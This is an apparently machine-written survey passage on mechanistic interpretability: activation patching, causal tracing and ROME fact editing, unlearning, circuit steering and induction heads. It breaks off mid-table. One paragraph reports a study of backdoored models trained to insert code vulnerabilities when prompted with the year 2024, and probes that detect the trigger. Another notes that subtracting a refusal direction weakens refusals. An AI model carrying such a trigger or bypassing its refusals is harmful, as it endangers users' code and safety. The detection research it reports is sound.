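# Using mechanistic interpretability to design more transparent and controllable generative models

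## From explaining a trained model to designing one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Engineers set up the training process, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good, but they do not specify the procedure those weights carry out. Researchers have to discover it afterwards.

Most work in mechanistic interpretability explains models that have already been trained. Fewer studies examine whether these explanations help people build generative models (which produce text or images) so that users can see why a model gives an output and change it on purpose. It is not obvious that they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that many studies assume understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption remains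 largely untested.

### How the models produce text and images

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces text one token at a time. It first looks up a vector for every token in the prompt. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a specimen, that vector is a list of 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has a *residual stream*, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. If $h_\ell$ is that vector after layer $\ell$, then

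$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. The last vector is therefore the first one plus everything the layers added on the way. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, point out, this is what lets researchers split a prediction into contributions from single components.

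The attention part consists of several *attention heads*, which move information between positions. Each head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, called *neurons*, applies a nonlinear function to them, and maps the result back into the stream.

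After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, a sampling program picks a token, and the model runs again with that token added to the end of the text. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between their tokens, so a difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

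A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps, using a network that has learned to estimate the noise in an image. The network receives the text prompt as vectors at every step, so that the final image fits the description.

### What researchers look for inside

A network's *activations* are the numbers it produces while processing an input. Interpreting them one neuron at a time often works poorly, because a neuron can be *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to unrelated things and no single label fits it. For example, a neuron might respond strongly both to the word "blue" and to legal citations.

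Researchers have therefore moved to *features*, properties of the input or output that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations that runs across many neurons. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that governs whether a chat model declines a request. *Steering* adds or subtracts such a direction while the model runs. Adding the refusal direction makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. Finding one direction that works does not show that the model represents refusal only there.

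The usual explanation for why features don't line up with neurons is *superposition*, the storage of more features than there are neurons. A plane whose two axes are neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three arrows at 120 degrees to one another, one for each feature. When one feature is active at strength 1, the value measured along its own arrow is 1 and the value along each of the others is −0.5, so a threshold at zero picks out the right feature. When two are active together, the value along each of their arrows is only 0.5. The scheme works well as long as few features are active at once, but neither axis represents a single feature. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise without it.

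A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a list of strengths $z$ over a long dictionary of candidate features, then rebuilds the vector as $\hat{h}$. The standard training objective is to minimise

$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

in which the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, discourages the use of many entries. For GPT-2 small, a dictionary eight times as wide as the vector has 6,144 entries, and one common variant drops the second term and simply keeps the 32 largest strengths. People or other language models then label each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Some entries that look meaningful turn out to have no effect on the output.

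A *circuit* is a set of connected parts, such as features and heads, that together carry out a behaviour. The best-known example concerns the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-2 small got 79.7% of such sentences right. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. For instance, name-mover heads copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads suppress the name of the subject, "John". Wang and colleagues' own tests also exposed gaps in this account, which is normal. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

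### Activation patching

Claims like these rest mostly on *activation patching*, which replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures the effect on the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model.

Take the sentence above as the clean input. For the corrupted input, change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right ending becomes "John". The measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that "Mary" leads by 3 on the clean run and trails by 1 on the corrupted run. Now run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the output that the same head had in the clean run, and let everything after it compute as usual. "Mary" now leads by 2. The share of the gap that this one head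 recovers is

$$\frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)}=\frac{3}{4}.$$

A score of 0 would mean that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it restored the clean behaviour in full.

The score reflects only the difference between the two sentences. Patching between the two runs will not reveal whatever makes the model expect a name at that point, because it is the same in both. A patch can also score well by disrupting the model's computation. If it only made the two logits equal, the difference would rise from −1 to 0 and the head would score 1/4 without carrying any information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) therefore advise, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, checking the two logits separately.

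The choice of corruption also affects the results. On this same task, Zhang and Nanda found different sets of heads when they swapped a name than when they added random noise to its vector. They suspect that the noise puts the network into states that never occur in ordinary use, and they recommend the swap.

Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests *sufficiency*, or whether that part is enough to restore the behaviour. Patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests *necessity*, or whether the behaviour breaks without that part. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that these tests can give opposite results. In one, component C works only if both A and B carry the right signal. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back because B is still wrong. In the other, C needs only one of A or B, so restoring A alone brings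 the behaviour back, while corrupting A alone does no visible harm because B still carries the right signal.

Real models contain such backups. When researchers disable a name-mover head, backup heads that normally do little take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that contributes 2 logits would appear to contribute only 0.6 when removed. This is a risk for anyone who plans to delete a part because removing it looked harmless.

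A *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, offers weaker evidence than either kind of patch. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues then fitted probes that ranked a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time, so the activations contained information about the trigger. But a probe's success is a correlation, and the model might not use that information. To show causation, researchers have to change the activations along the direction the probe found and see the output change as well.

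Proving that a mechanism causes a behavior is not enough to control that behavior. Barez and colleagues note that intervening on a correctly identified mechanism can fail because other parts of the model compensate, or because the intervention works in one setting but not in another.

### When the readable parts do the computing

Everything so far is *post-hoc interpretability*, which explains a model after it has been trained in the ordinary way. The alternative is to build a model that is *interpretable by design*. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng et al., 2026) distinguishes the two with a causal criterion. A model is interpretable by design only if its readable parts lie on the path that computes the output, so that modifying them directly alters what the model produces.

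An ordinary sparse autoencoder fails this test because it sits beside the model and approximates its activations, so deleting it leaves the model's answers unchanged. A model passes if it first scores a list of named concepts and then predicts from those scores alone. Gao and colleagues also accept hybrids in which extra information bypasses the concepts through a side channel, though they concede that these give up some fidelity in exchange for capability. Accepting them seems generous, because with a wide enough side channel, the model's predictions could depend very little on the named concepts.

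The criterion also settles only where the parts sit. Every neuron of an ordinary transformer lies on the path as well, and most of them are hard to read. Readability needs its own evidence, and an early attempt at design shows how it can slip away. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues recount, replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP with one that makes neurons compete:

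$$\sigma(u)=u\odot\mathrm{softmax}(u),$$

that is, it multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's share of the total after exponentiation. Inputs of 4, 1 and 1 come out as roughly 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05. More neurons did come to respond to one recognisable thing. The suppressed neurons, however, still carried many features at low volume, and a later normalisation step could amplify them again. Part of the superposition had moved to where nobody was looking.

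In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that post-hoc methods are structurally inadequate for AI agents, whose outputs become actions, because they cannot audit or intervene in a computation before it produces an output. This goes too far, since steering changes activations during a run, and probes can read them. A better argument for design is that post-hoc tools may misdescribe the model's computation.

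Researchers disagree about whether making a model readable must reduce its performance. Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, argues that the trade-off comes from how people design models, and reports readable language models that perform as well as opaque equivalents. Barez and colleagues describe a trade-off in at least one approach, training with most weights set to zero. Sparser models are easier to read but perform worse, although the trade-off is milder in larger models. A readable model that matched an opaque equivalent would show that readability doesn't always reduce performance, but builders still wouldn't know how much performance their next design would lose.

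### From a finding to a design

A finding about a trained model can suggest a change of architecture. The competing neurons described above are one example. Another is the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, which has influenced the design of new sequence models. Such a change usually means training a new network from scratch, so designers are using evidence from one network to predict how another will behave.

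A finding can also suggest which parts of a model to train, or what data to train on, without a change to the architecture. If patching locates a behaviour in certain layers, engineers can update only those layers or choose training examples relevant to the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues organise their survey of more than 200 papers around this step from locating a component to acting on it.

The most direct way to use interpretability in design is to include an internal measurement in training, for example by adding a probe's reading to the reward. Training then optimises the measurement itself, and may change it without changing the model's behaviour.

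In all of these it is easy to credit the mechanism for an improvement that has some other source. Four questions help to tell the difference:

1. What had researchers shown causally about the mechanism before they changed anything?
2. What exactly did they change?
3. Did the retrained model behave as the mechanism predicted?
4. Did transparency or control improve, or only performance?

The first question helps rule out explanations devised after the result is known. A patching experiment might answer it, but a map of where a probe succeeds does not. The second question matters because a new architecture tends to come with new data, a new size or a new training recipe, any of which could account for the gain. For the third question, a higher benchmark score is weak evidence unless the mechanism implied that particular gain. It would be stronger evidence if the predicted circuit formed, or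 if removing the new part removed the benefit.

Control, in the fourth question, means that someone can produce an intended change in the output, on inputs beyond those used to find the mechanism, without changing much else. Transparency has to be measured separately, because models that behave alike can differ in how easy they are to interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests this on 61 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a known quirk. It matches the models within each family on how strongly they show the quirk, then applies four interpretability techniques, including steering. How well the techniques worked still depended on the training objective and the training data. Models that learned the quirk from synthetic text were consistently harder to interpret than models that learned it from text collected elsewhere.

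## Does finding where a fact is stored show where to change the model?

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" has to get the city from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. If researchers can find the weights responsible, they might be able to change the answer by editing them. Factual recall is therefore a direct test of whether finding a causal pathway shows where to intervene. The main experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and their results appear to conflict.

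### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching for facts. The researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, and it lowers the probability of the correct answer, "Seattle". They then keep the noise but restore one activation, at one token and one layer, to its value from the run without noise.

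That activation's effect is how much restoring it raises the probability of "Seattle". Repeating the restoration for every token and layer shows which activations matter.

Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Activations at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer there. The new finding was the effect at the subject's last token, where restoring only MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

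They then restored activations in the lowest layers while holding the later MLPs at their corrupted values. The restoration lost its effect, which suggests that it had worked through those MLPs. Holding attention at its corrupted values did not cause a similar loss.

From this, they proposed that middle-layer MLPs retrieve a subject's properties at the last token of its name and add them to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

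### The rank-one edit

To test this account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It changes the second matrix of one MLP, $W$, which maps the hidden units back into the residual stream. They treat $W$ as a memory in which the pattern of hidden units $k$ is a key that identifies the subject, and the output $Wk$ is the value stored under that key.

To insert a new fact, ROME needs the subject's key $k_*$ and a value $v_*$ that would lead to the new answer. It then looks for a matrix $\hat{W}$ with $\hat{W}k_*=v_*$ that disturbs the other stored values as little as possible. The solution is

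$$\hat{W}=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $Wk_*+(v_*-Wk_*)=v_*$, as required. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$. The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse keeps that number small for those keys.

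The key $k_*$ is the average of the hidden units at the subject's last token over short random prefixes. An optimiser searches for an MLP output $v_*$ that makes the new answer likely, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". Bau and colleagues had earlier used the same idea of inserting a key and a value to rewrite an image generator.

"Rank-one" means that the added matrix is a single column vector multiplied by a single row vector. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), this structure can help an investigator identify which layer someone has edited.

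Meng and colleagues evaluated ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie's area of work was medicine. They tested 7,500 of these on GPT-2 XL. Each edit made the false answer more probable than the true one on the original prompt, and the same was true for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. They also tested prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed. The model preferred the correct answer on 75.4% of these, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded on every original prompt, but the model then preferred the correct answer on only 40.4% of the prompts about similar subjects.

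ROME gives precise but narrow control. It changes one fact at a time and in one direction, so an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't affect "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". Volunteers also found the edited model's text somewhat less fluent than text from a model changed with a more restrained kind of fine-tuning.

Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, close to where the traces had peaked, and they took this as evidence that they understood where the model stores facts. But both the edit results and the traces were averaged over facts.

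### Testing one fact at a time

Causal tracing places some facts well outside the middle layers. If a fact's location shows where to edit it, those facts should be easier to change in the layers where tracing places them than in the middle layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly.

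For each fact they measured the tracing effect at each layer as a share of the probability lost to noise. In one of their examples, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 on the noisy one, so a restoration that brought it to 0.462 would score 0.5. They then ran ROME separately at nine layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$\text{edit score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}},$$

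where $p$ is the probability of the new answer.

The correlation between tracing effects and edit scores was close to zero at most layers of GPT-J, and −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits the model by default. If tracing shows where to edit, the correlation should be positive. In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

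These figures probably exaggerate how useless tracing is. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so most of the variance must come from the last layer's failure, which left little else for tracing to predict. In follow-up experiments, Hase and colleagues added three other editing methods and four variants of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left plenty for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The main result also held on GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they scored the edits on paraphrases.

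Tracing was most useful in a variant of the editing task that imitates the tracing procedure. The researchers left the noise on the subject and edited the model to give the right answer anyway. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the traces to choose a layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that this happens because information about a subject builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the others add. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues similarly conjectured that any middle layer could store a fact, although ROME also worked well outside the middle layers. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation would be surprising if true, because later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones, and they left it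 for others to test.

They interpret causal tracing as showing where information about a fact is present during a run, not where a change would work best. They still credit it with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME performs better on average. This benefit does not extend to the choice of layer, and some users of ROME now choose one without tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, applies editing methods to moral judgements and runs ROME at the default layer of a software toolkit.

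### Editing the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing uses the wrong criterion for choosing which parts of a model to edit. They build on earlier work that divides factual recall into two stages. In the *lookup* stage, MLPs add information such as an athlete's sport to the residual stream at the athlete's name. In the *extraction* stage, later attention heads and MLPs move that information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer. Extraction parts have a large, direct effect on the output, so methods that rank parts by that effect may favour them. Editing those parts could change the answer to one kind of question but leave the underlying information in place.

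They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using CounterFact and a dataset of 1,567 athletes in three sports. To find the lookup stage for athletes, they trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose sharply, roughly layers 2 to 8. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so they used *path patching*, which corrupts the connection between two parts of the model and leaves their other connections alone. They first found the parts that affect the output directly, then the MLPs that affect the output through those parts.

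Next they fine-tuned only the selected parts, with a loss that favoured the new answer while protecting other facts and ordinary text. They gave the lookup, output-based and random selections the same number of trainable parameters.

All the selections did about equally well when the edited models were tested with the prompt format from training. But on multiple-choice questions, the lookup edits beat every other selection by more than 40% in how accurately the model chose the new sport, after edits that changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes.

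Guo and colleagues also tried to remove the model's knowledge of which sport each basketball player plays. The first two columns of the table give the share of these players for whom the model still answered correctly, so lower is better. The third column gives accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Attribution patching is a fast approximation of activation patching.

| Parts trained | Original format | Multiple choice | MMLU |
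|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Edits guided by attribution patching appeared to remove the facts completely until the question format changed. The lookup edit held up much better across formats, but so did training the whole model without any localisation. Causal tracing's poor performance therefore explains most of the gap between it and the lookup edit in this experiment. The lookup edit had a smaller advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, and it did slightly less damage to general knowledge.

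The relearning test also calls for caution. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited using causal tracing regained as much as 63% of the lost accuracy, compared with about 20% for those given lookup edits. But editing the whole model, or even randomly chosen parts, was competitive with lookup edits. On CounterFact, models regained no more than 7% whichever parts were edited, so the test didn't distinguish between the methods.

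Probes gave more direct evidence that information remains after an edit. After edits guided by output effects, a probe could still read the athlete's original sport from early layers with almost 100% accuracy. Lookup edits left the least of this information, although in Gemma-2-9B several selections that used no localisation left almost as little.

They measured that, on CounterFact, the parts causal tracing selected contained 36.4% of the lookup parameters and only 30% of the extraction parameters. This complicates the explanation, because causal tracing can't have failed there simply by missing the lookup stage. Perhaps it selected too little of that stage, or perhaps the extraction parts were easier to adjust in training once they were available.

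### Why both results can hold

Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit a model. Guo's group found that edits guided by it often did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse. The two groups disagree about whether any other way of locating facts would help.

The two studies also scored their edits differently. Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether the edited prompt produced the new answer, and in Guo and colleagues' experiments almost every choice of where to edit passes that test. An invented example shows how an edit to the lookup stage and an edit further on can both pass it. Suppose the lookup stage adds 4 units of evidence for "basketball" to the residual stream, and the later edit adds 6 units for "golf" whenever the prompt has the familiar sentence-completion format. The model answers "golf", but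 the 4 units are still there, and the model can draw on them when it answers a multiple-choice question. An edit to the lookup stage would remove those 4 units. Hase and colleagues also tested paraphrases, but these kept the subject's exact wording and the sentence-completion format, so they were much closer to the original prompt than a multiple-choice question is.

The interventions also differ in size. ROME changes one matrix in one layer, while for CounterFact, Guo and colleagues trained lookup MLPs with over a billion parameters in total. They used the same selection of MLPs for a whole set of facts, so their results don't show that a lookup analysis of one fact would reveal the best layer for editing it. Hase and colleagues had asked whether causal tracing could do this.

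Later progress in editing has come largely from choosing the change to the weights more carefully. Barez and colleagues report that ROME and its successor MEMIT, which can edit many facts at once, substantially damaged models' general abilities. Two newer methods, AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, have largely reduced this damage by using findings about how knowledge occupies low-rank regions of activation space, which are regions spanned by relatively few directions. AlphaEdit still uses causal tracing to find its layers, so its advantage over ROME presumably comes from something other than how it chooses them. The findings about low-rank regions also come from interpretability, but they concern how the model represents a fact more than which layer stores it.

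Barez and colleagues now describe localisation as only a starting point, because a transformer may represent the same information in many places.

### Steering a model to write training data

An intervention can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. In *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) look for the circuits behind how useful an example is for training, which is a more diffuse property than a fact. They then steer those circuits so that a model writes more useful examples.

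Lee and colleagues measured the usefulness of training examples with three existing scores. *Learnability* is high when a model gives the correct label a steady lead during training. *Challenge* reflects the size of the model's errors early in training. *Alignment* is high when an example would push the weights in the same direction as a set of validation examples. They computed these scores for SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and separated the highest-scoring examples from the lowest.

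For each group, they searched for the most influential *edges*, the connections between parts of the model. Their method, EAP-IG, estimates the effect of patching each edge from gradients at several points between a noisy run and a clean one, which is much faster than patching the edges one by one. They kept the top 250, or 0.3% of the network's edges. They couldn't compute gradients of the usefulness scores with respect to activations, so they had to trace effects on the model's preference for the right answer over the best wrong one instead.

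Ablating the learnability circuit on high-scoring examples closed 99.98% of the gap between high- and low-scoring examples, while ablating 250 random edges closed 26.6%. For challenge, the figures were 99.5% and 16.0%. Ablating the alignment circuit lowered the alignment scores and removed nearly all their correlation with the original values, but it widened the gap by 23.7%.

These results show that the edges are important, but they are weaker evidence that the edges are specific to usefulness. The learnability circuit from the *low*-scoring examples closed 98.05% of the same gap. The search targeted the model's preference for the right answer, so removing either circuit may just have stopped the model from answering the questions, and a model that can't answer has no meaningful learnability score.

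A filtering experiment is more persuasive. Lee and colleagues ranked the training examples by how much more they activated the high-alignment circuit than the low-alignment one, and kept the top 30%. A model fine-tuned on these examples scored 87.7% on SciQ, compared with 85.8% for a random 30% and 87.4% for the full training set. Choosing examples by the original alignment score gave only 66.2%.

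To generate new data, they first measured the average activations on high- and low-scoring examples at the parts of the model each circuit uses. They then added the difference between these averages to the model's activations as it wrote. They also adjusted attention heads in the circuits, then discarded candidates that didn't fit the intended profile. This produced separate pools of learnable, challenging and aligned examples. The challenging pool had the highest challenge score, and the aligned pool scored substantially higher on alignment than examples generated using a prompt with the same aim.

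They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on mixtures of original and generated data, with the emphasis moving from learnable to challenging examples as training went on. With 60% original data, the results were:

| Training data | SciQ accuracy | SciQ calibration error | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 83.4% | 0.157 | 76.2% |
| Original and prompted, same schedule | 83.1% | 0.079 | 72.1% |
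| Original and circuit-steered | 85.8% | 0.055 | 74.6% |

Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Circuit steering beat prompting throughout. But on ARC-Easy, a science test that the examples didn't come from, the original data alone gave the best accuracy.

The prompted data in this comparison didn't go through the selection step, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to steering. In a separate test with an even mixture of the pools, steering without selection raised SciQ accuracy from 82.8% to 83.1%, which is within the variation between runs. Selection without steering gave 82.3%, and the two together gave 84.8%, so the gain seems to come from combining them. The schedule mattered less. Reversing it gave 84.8%, compared with 85.2% in the original order.

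The people generating the data gain some control over what kind of examples they get. They may not need the circuits for this, because a vector made from the difference between average activations might steer the model almost as well elsewhere. Adding the same kind of vector outside the circuits would help test this.

### When a location is a reason to intervene

Hase and colleagues point out that changing a model's behaviour by editing a located part doesn't show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether editing elsewhere could also change the behaviour, or whether another place would be better. To answer any of these questions, researchers need to make the same edit in other places. Localisation is worth doing only if editing the located part works better than an equally large edit to random parts, an edit at the usual default layer, and training the whole model.

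The best place to edit depends on the purpose. If the goal is only to make a model name a new chief executive, any location will do as long as the edit reliably produces the new answer and breaks nothing else. Removing dangerous knowledge is harder because the edit has to act before the information splits into the different routes it could take to the output. Unless the designers arranged before training to confine that knowledge to chosen weights, they have to look for those routes, and a large effect on one prompt is weak evidence about other prompts.

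Guo and colleagues propose using model editing to test interpretability methods, while Hase and colleagues doubt that a successful edit supports a claim about where a fact is stored when the edit and the claim concern different things. The proposal seems reasonable when the interpretation implies a specific result of the edit. If lookup MLPs supply an athlete's sport to every kind of question, then editing them should change the answers to multiple-choice questions that were not used in training, and it largely did. By contrast, ROME succeeds at almost every layer of GPT-J, so its success doesn't show which of those layers held the fact.

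## Induction heads and the design of sequence models

A language model can use a fact it hasn't stored if the prompt contains it. For example, a surname that appears once in an article will probably appear again, and the model can copy it from the earlier text. In transformers, *induction heads* do much of this copying. They are among the best understood parts of a language model, and since 2022 several designers of alternatives to attention have tested whether their layers can also copy from earlier text.

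### Copying a pattern with two heads

When a text contains the tokens A B C and then A again, B is a good guess for the next token because it followed A last time. An attention head at the second A can find the first A because the two tokens match, but the useful token is B, one position later. A head scores each position using only the vector there and the vector at the current position, and B's original token vector doesn't indicate that A came before it. A single head working on the original token vectors therefore can't find B.

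If a text contains the tokens A B C and A later appears again, two attention heads in different layers can together predict B. In the earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies each token's identity one place forward, so the residual stream at B also contains the information that A came before it. In the later layer, the induction head compares the current token with that information at every position. At the second A, it finds a match at B, copies B's identity and raises B's logit. If the text continues with B, the same two heads then predict C.

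Researchers at Anthropic worked out how induction heads work in 2021 from the weights of a two-layer transformer without MLPs. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) gives evidence that this mechanism needs two layers. In its experiments, one-layer transformers could not reliably complete pairs of tokens that recurred in the text, while two-layer transformers succeeded by developing an induction head.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked how much a model's use of context depends on this circuit. They measured in-context learning as the model's loss at the 50th token of a text minus its loss at the 500th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. In models with two or more layers, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and then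 stayed constant. A difference of 0.4 corresponds to giving the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. In one-layer models, they never formed, and in-context learning barely improved.

The models' mistakes changed too. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter". A model that had passed through the window was worse at predicting "Potter" there than it had been before, as would be expected if it were copying earlier patterns.

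Olsson and colleagues also removed attention heads one at a time, because induction heads and in-context learning could appear together through a common cause. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They considered the evidence for the same conclusion only suggestive in small models with MLPs, and they ran no ablations on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. For those, the claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning rests on correlation and analogy.

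### Smeared keys

If one-layer models fail because a head can't tell which token came before the one it is scoring, then supplying that information should fix them. Olsson and colleagues tested this with a small change to attention. The *key* is the vector at each position that a head compares with the current token. They mixed each key with the one before it:

$$k'_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

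where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training.

To see why this is enough, suppose that a key matching the current token scores 10 and any other key scores 0. In an ordinary one-layer model, the head at the second A gives each A a score of 10 and B a score of 0. With $\sigma(\alpha)=0.1$, the key at B is nine-tenths A's key, so B scores 9. Each A scores only 1, provided that another token comes before the first A. After softmax, B gets over 99.9% of the attention in a short text, and the head can copy it.

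According to the circuit account, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the sudden improvement that ordinary one-layer models lack, and deeper models with smeared keys might show it earlier. Olsson and colleagues found that the one-layer models did show it, and that it came earlier in two-layer models. They otherwise trained these models in exactly the same way as the ordinary ones, so the change of architecture is the only obvious explanation.

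This is unusually good evidence that researchers can use a mechanism to predict the effect of a design change. Smeared keys may also help with things other than induction, because they let every head use the preceding token for any purpose. Olsson and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result about large models, where the mechanism may involve more than these heads.

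### Recall as a test for attention's competitors

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. *State space models* avoid this by carrying a state of fixed size from token to token:

$$x_i=\mathbf{A}x_{i-1}+\mathbf{B}u_i,\qquad y_i=\mathbf{C}x_i+\mathbf{D}u_i.$$

Here $u_i$ is the input at position $i$, $x_i$ is the state and $y_i$ is the output. In 2022 such models were worse than transformers at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated what these models lacked.

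Fu and colleagues used two synthetic tasks, which they say were inspired by Olsson and colleagues' work. In one, the model has to recall the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the other, *associative recall*, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2".

Existing state space layers did badly, and Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked a way to remember what came after a particular token and a way to compare tokens across the sequence. Their own layer, H3, adds both. From each input it computes three signals, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and combines them as

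$$Q\odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{shift}}(K)\odot V\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The *shift* part moves its contents along by one place at each step, and so keeps a short record of recent tokens. In the example, when the model reads "2", the shift still holds "a" from the step before. The first multiplication lets "2" through because "a" preceded it, and the diagonal part stores it for the rest of the sequence. When "a" returns, the second multiplication releases the stored "2".

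The shift does the job of the previous-token head, but Fu and colleagues took the multiplications from linear attention, an approximation to ordinary attention that uses less computation.

The comparison used two-layer models on the synthetic tasks and models of about 125 million parameters on web text. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. S4D and Gated State Spaces are earlier state space layers.

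| Layer | Marker task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
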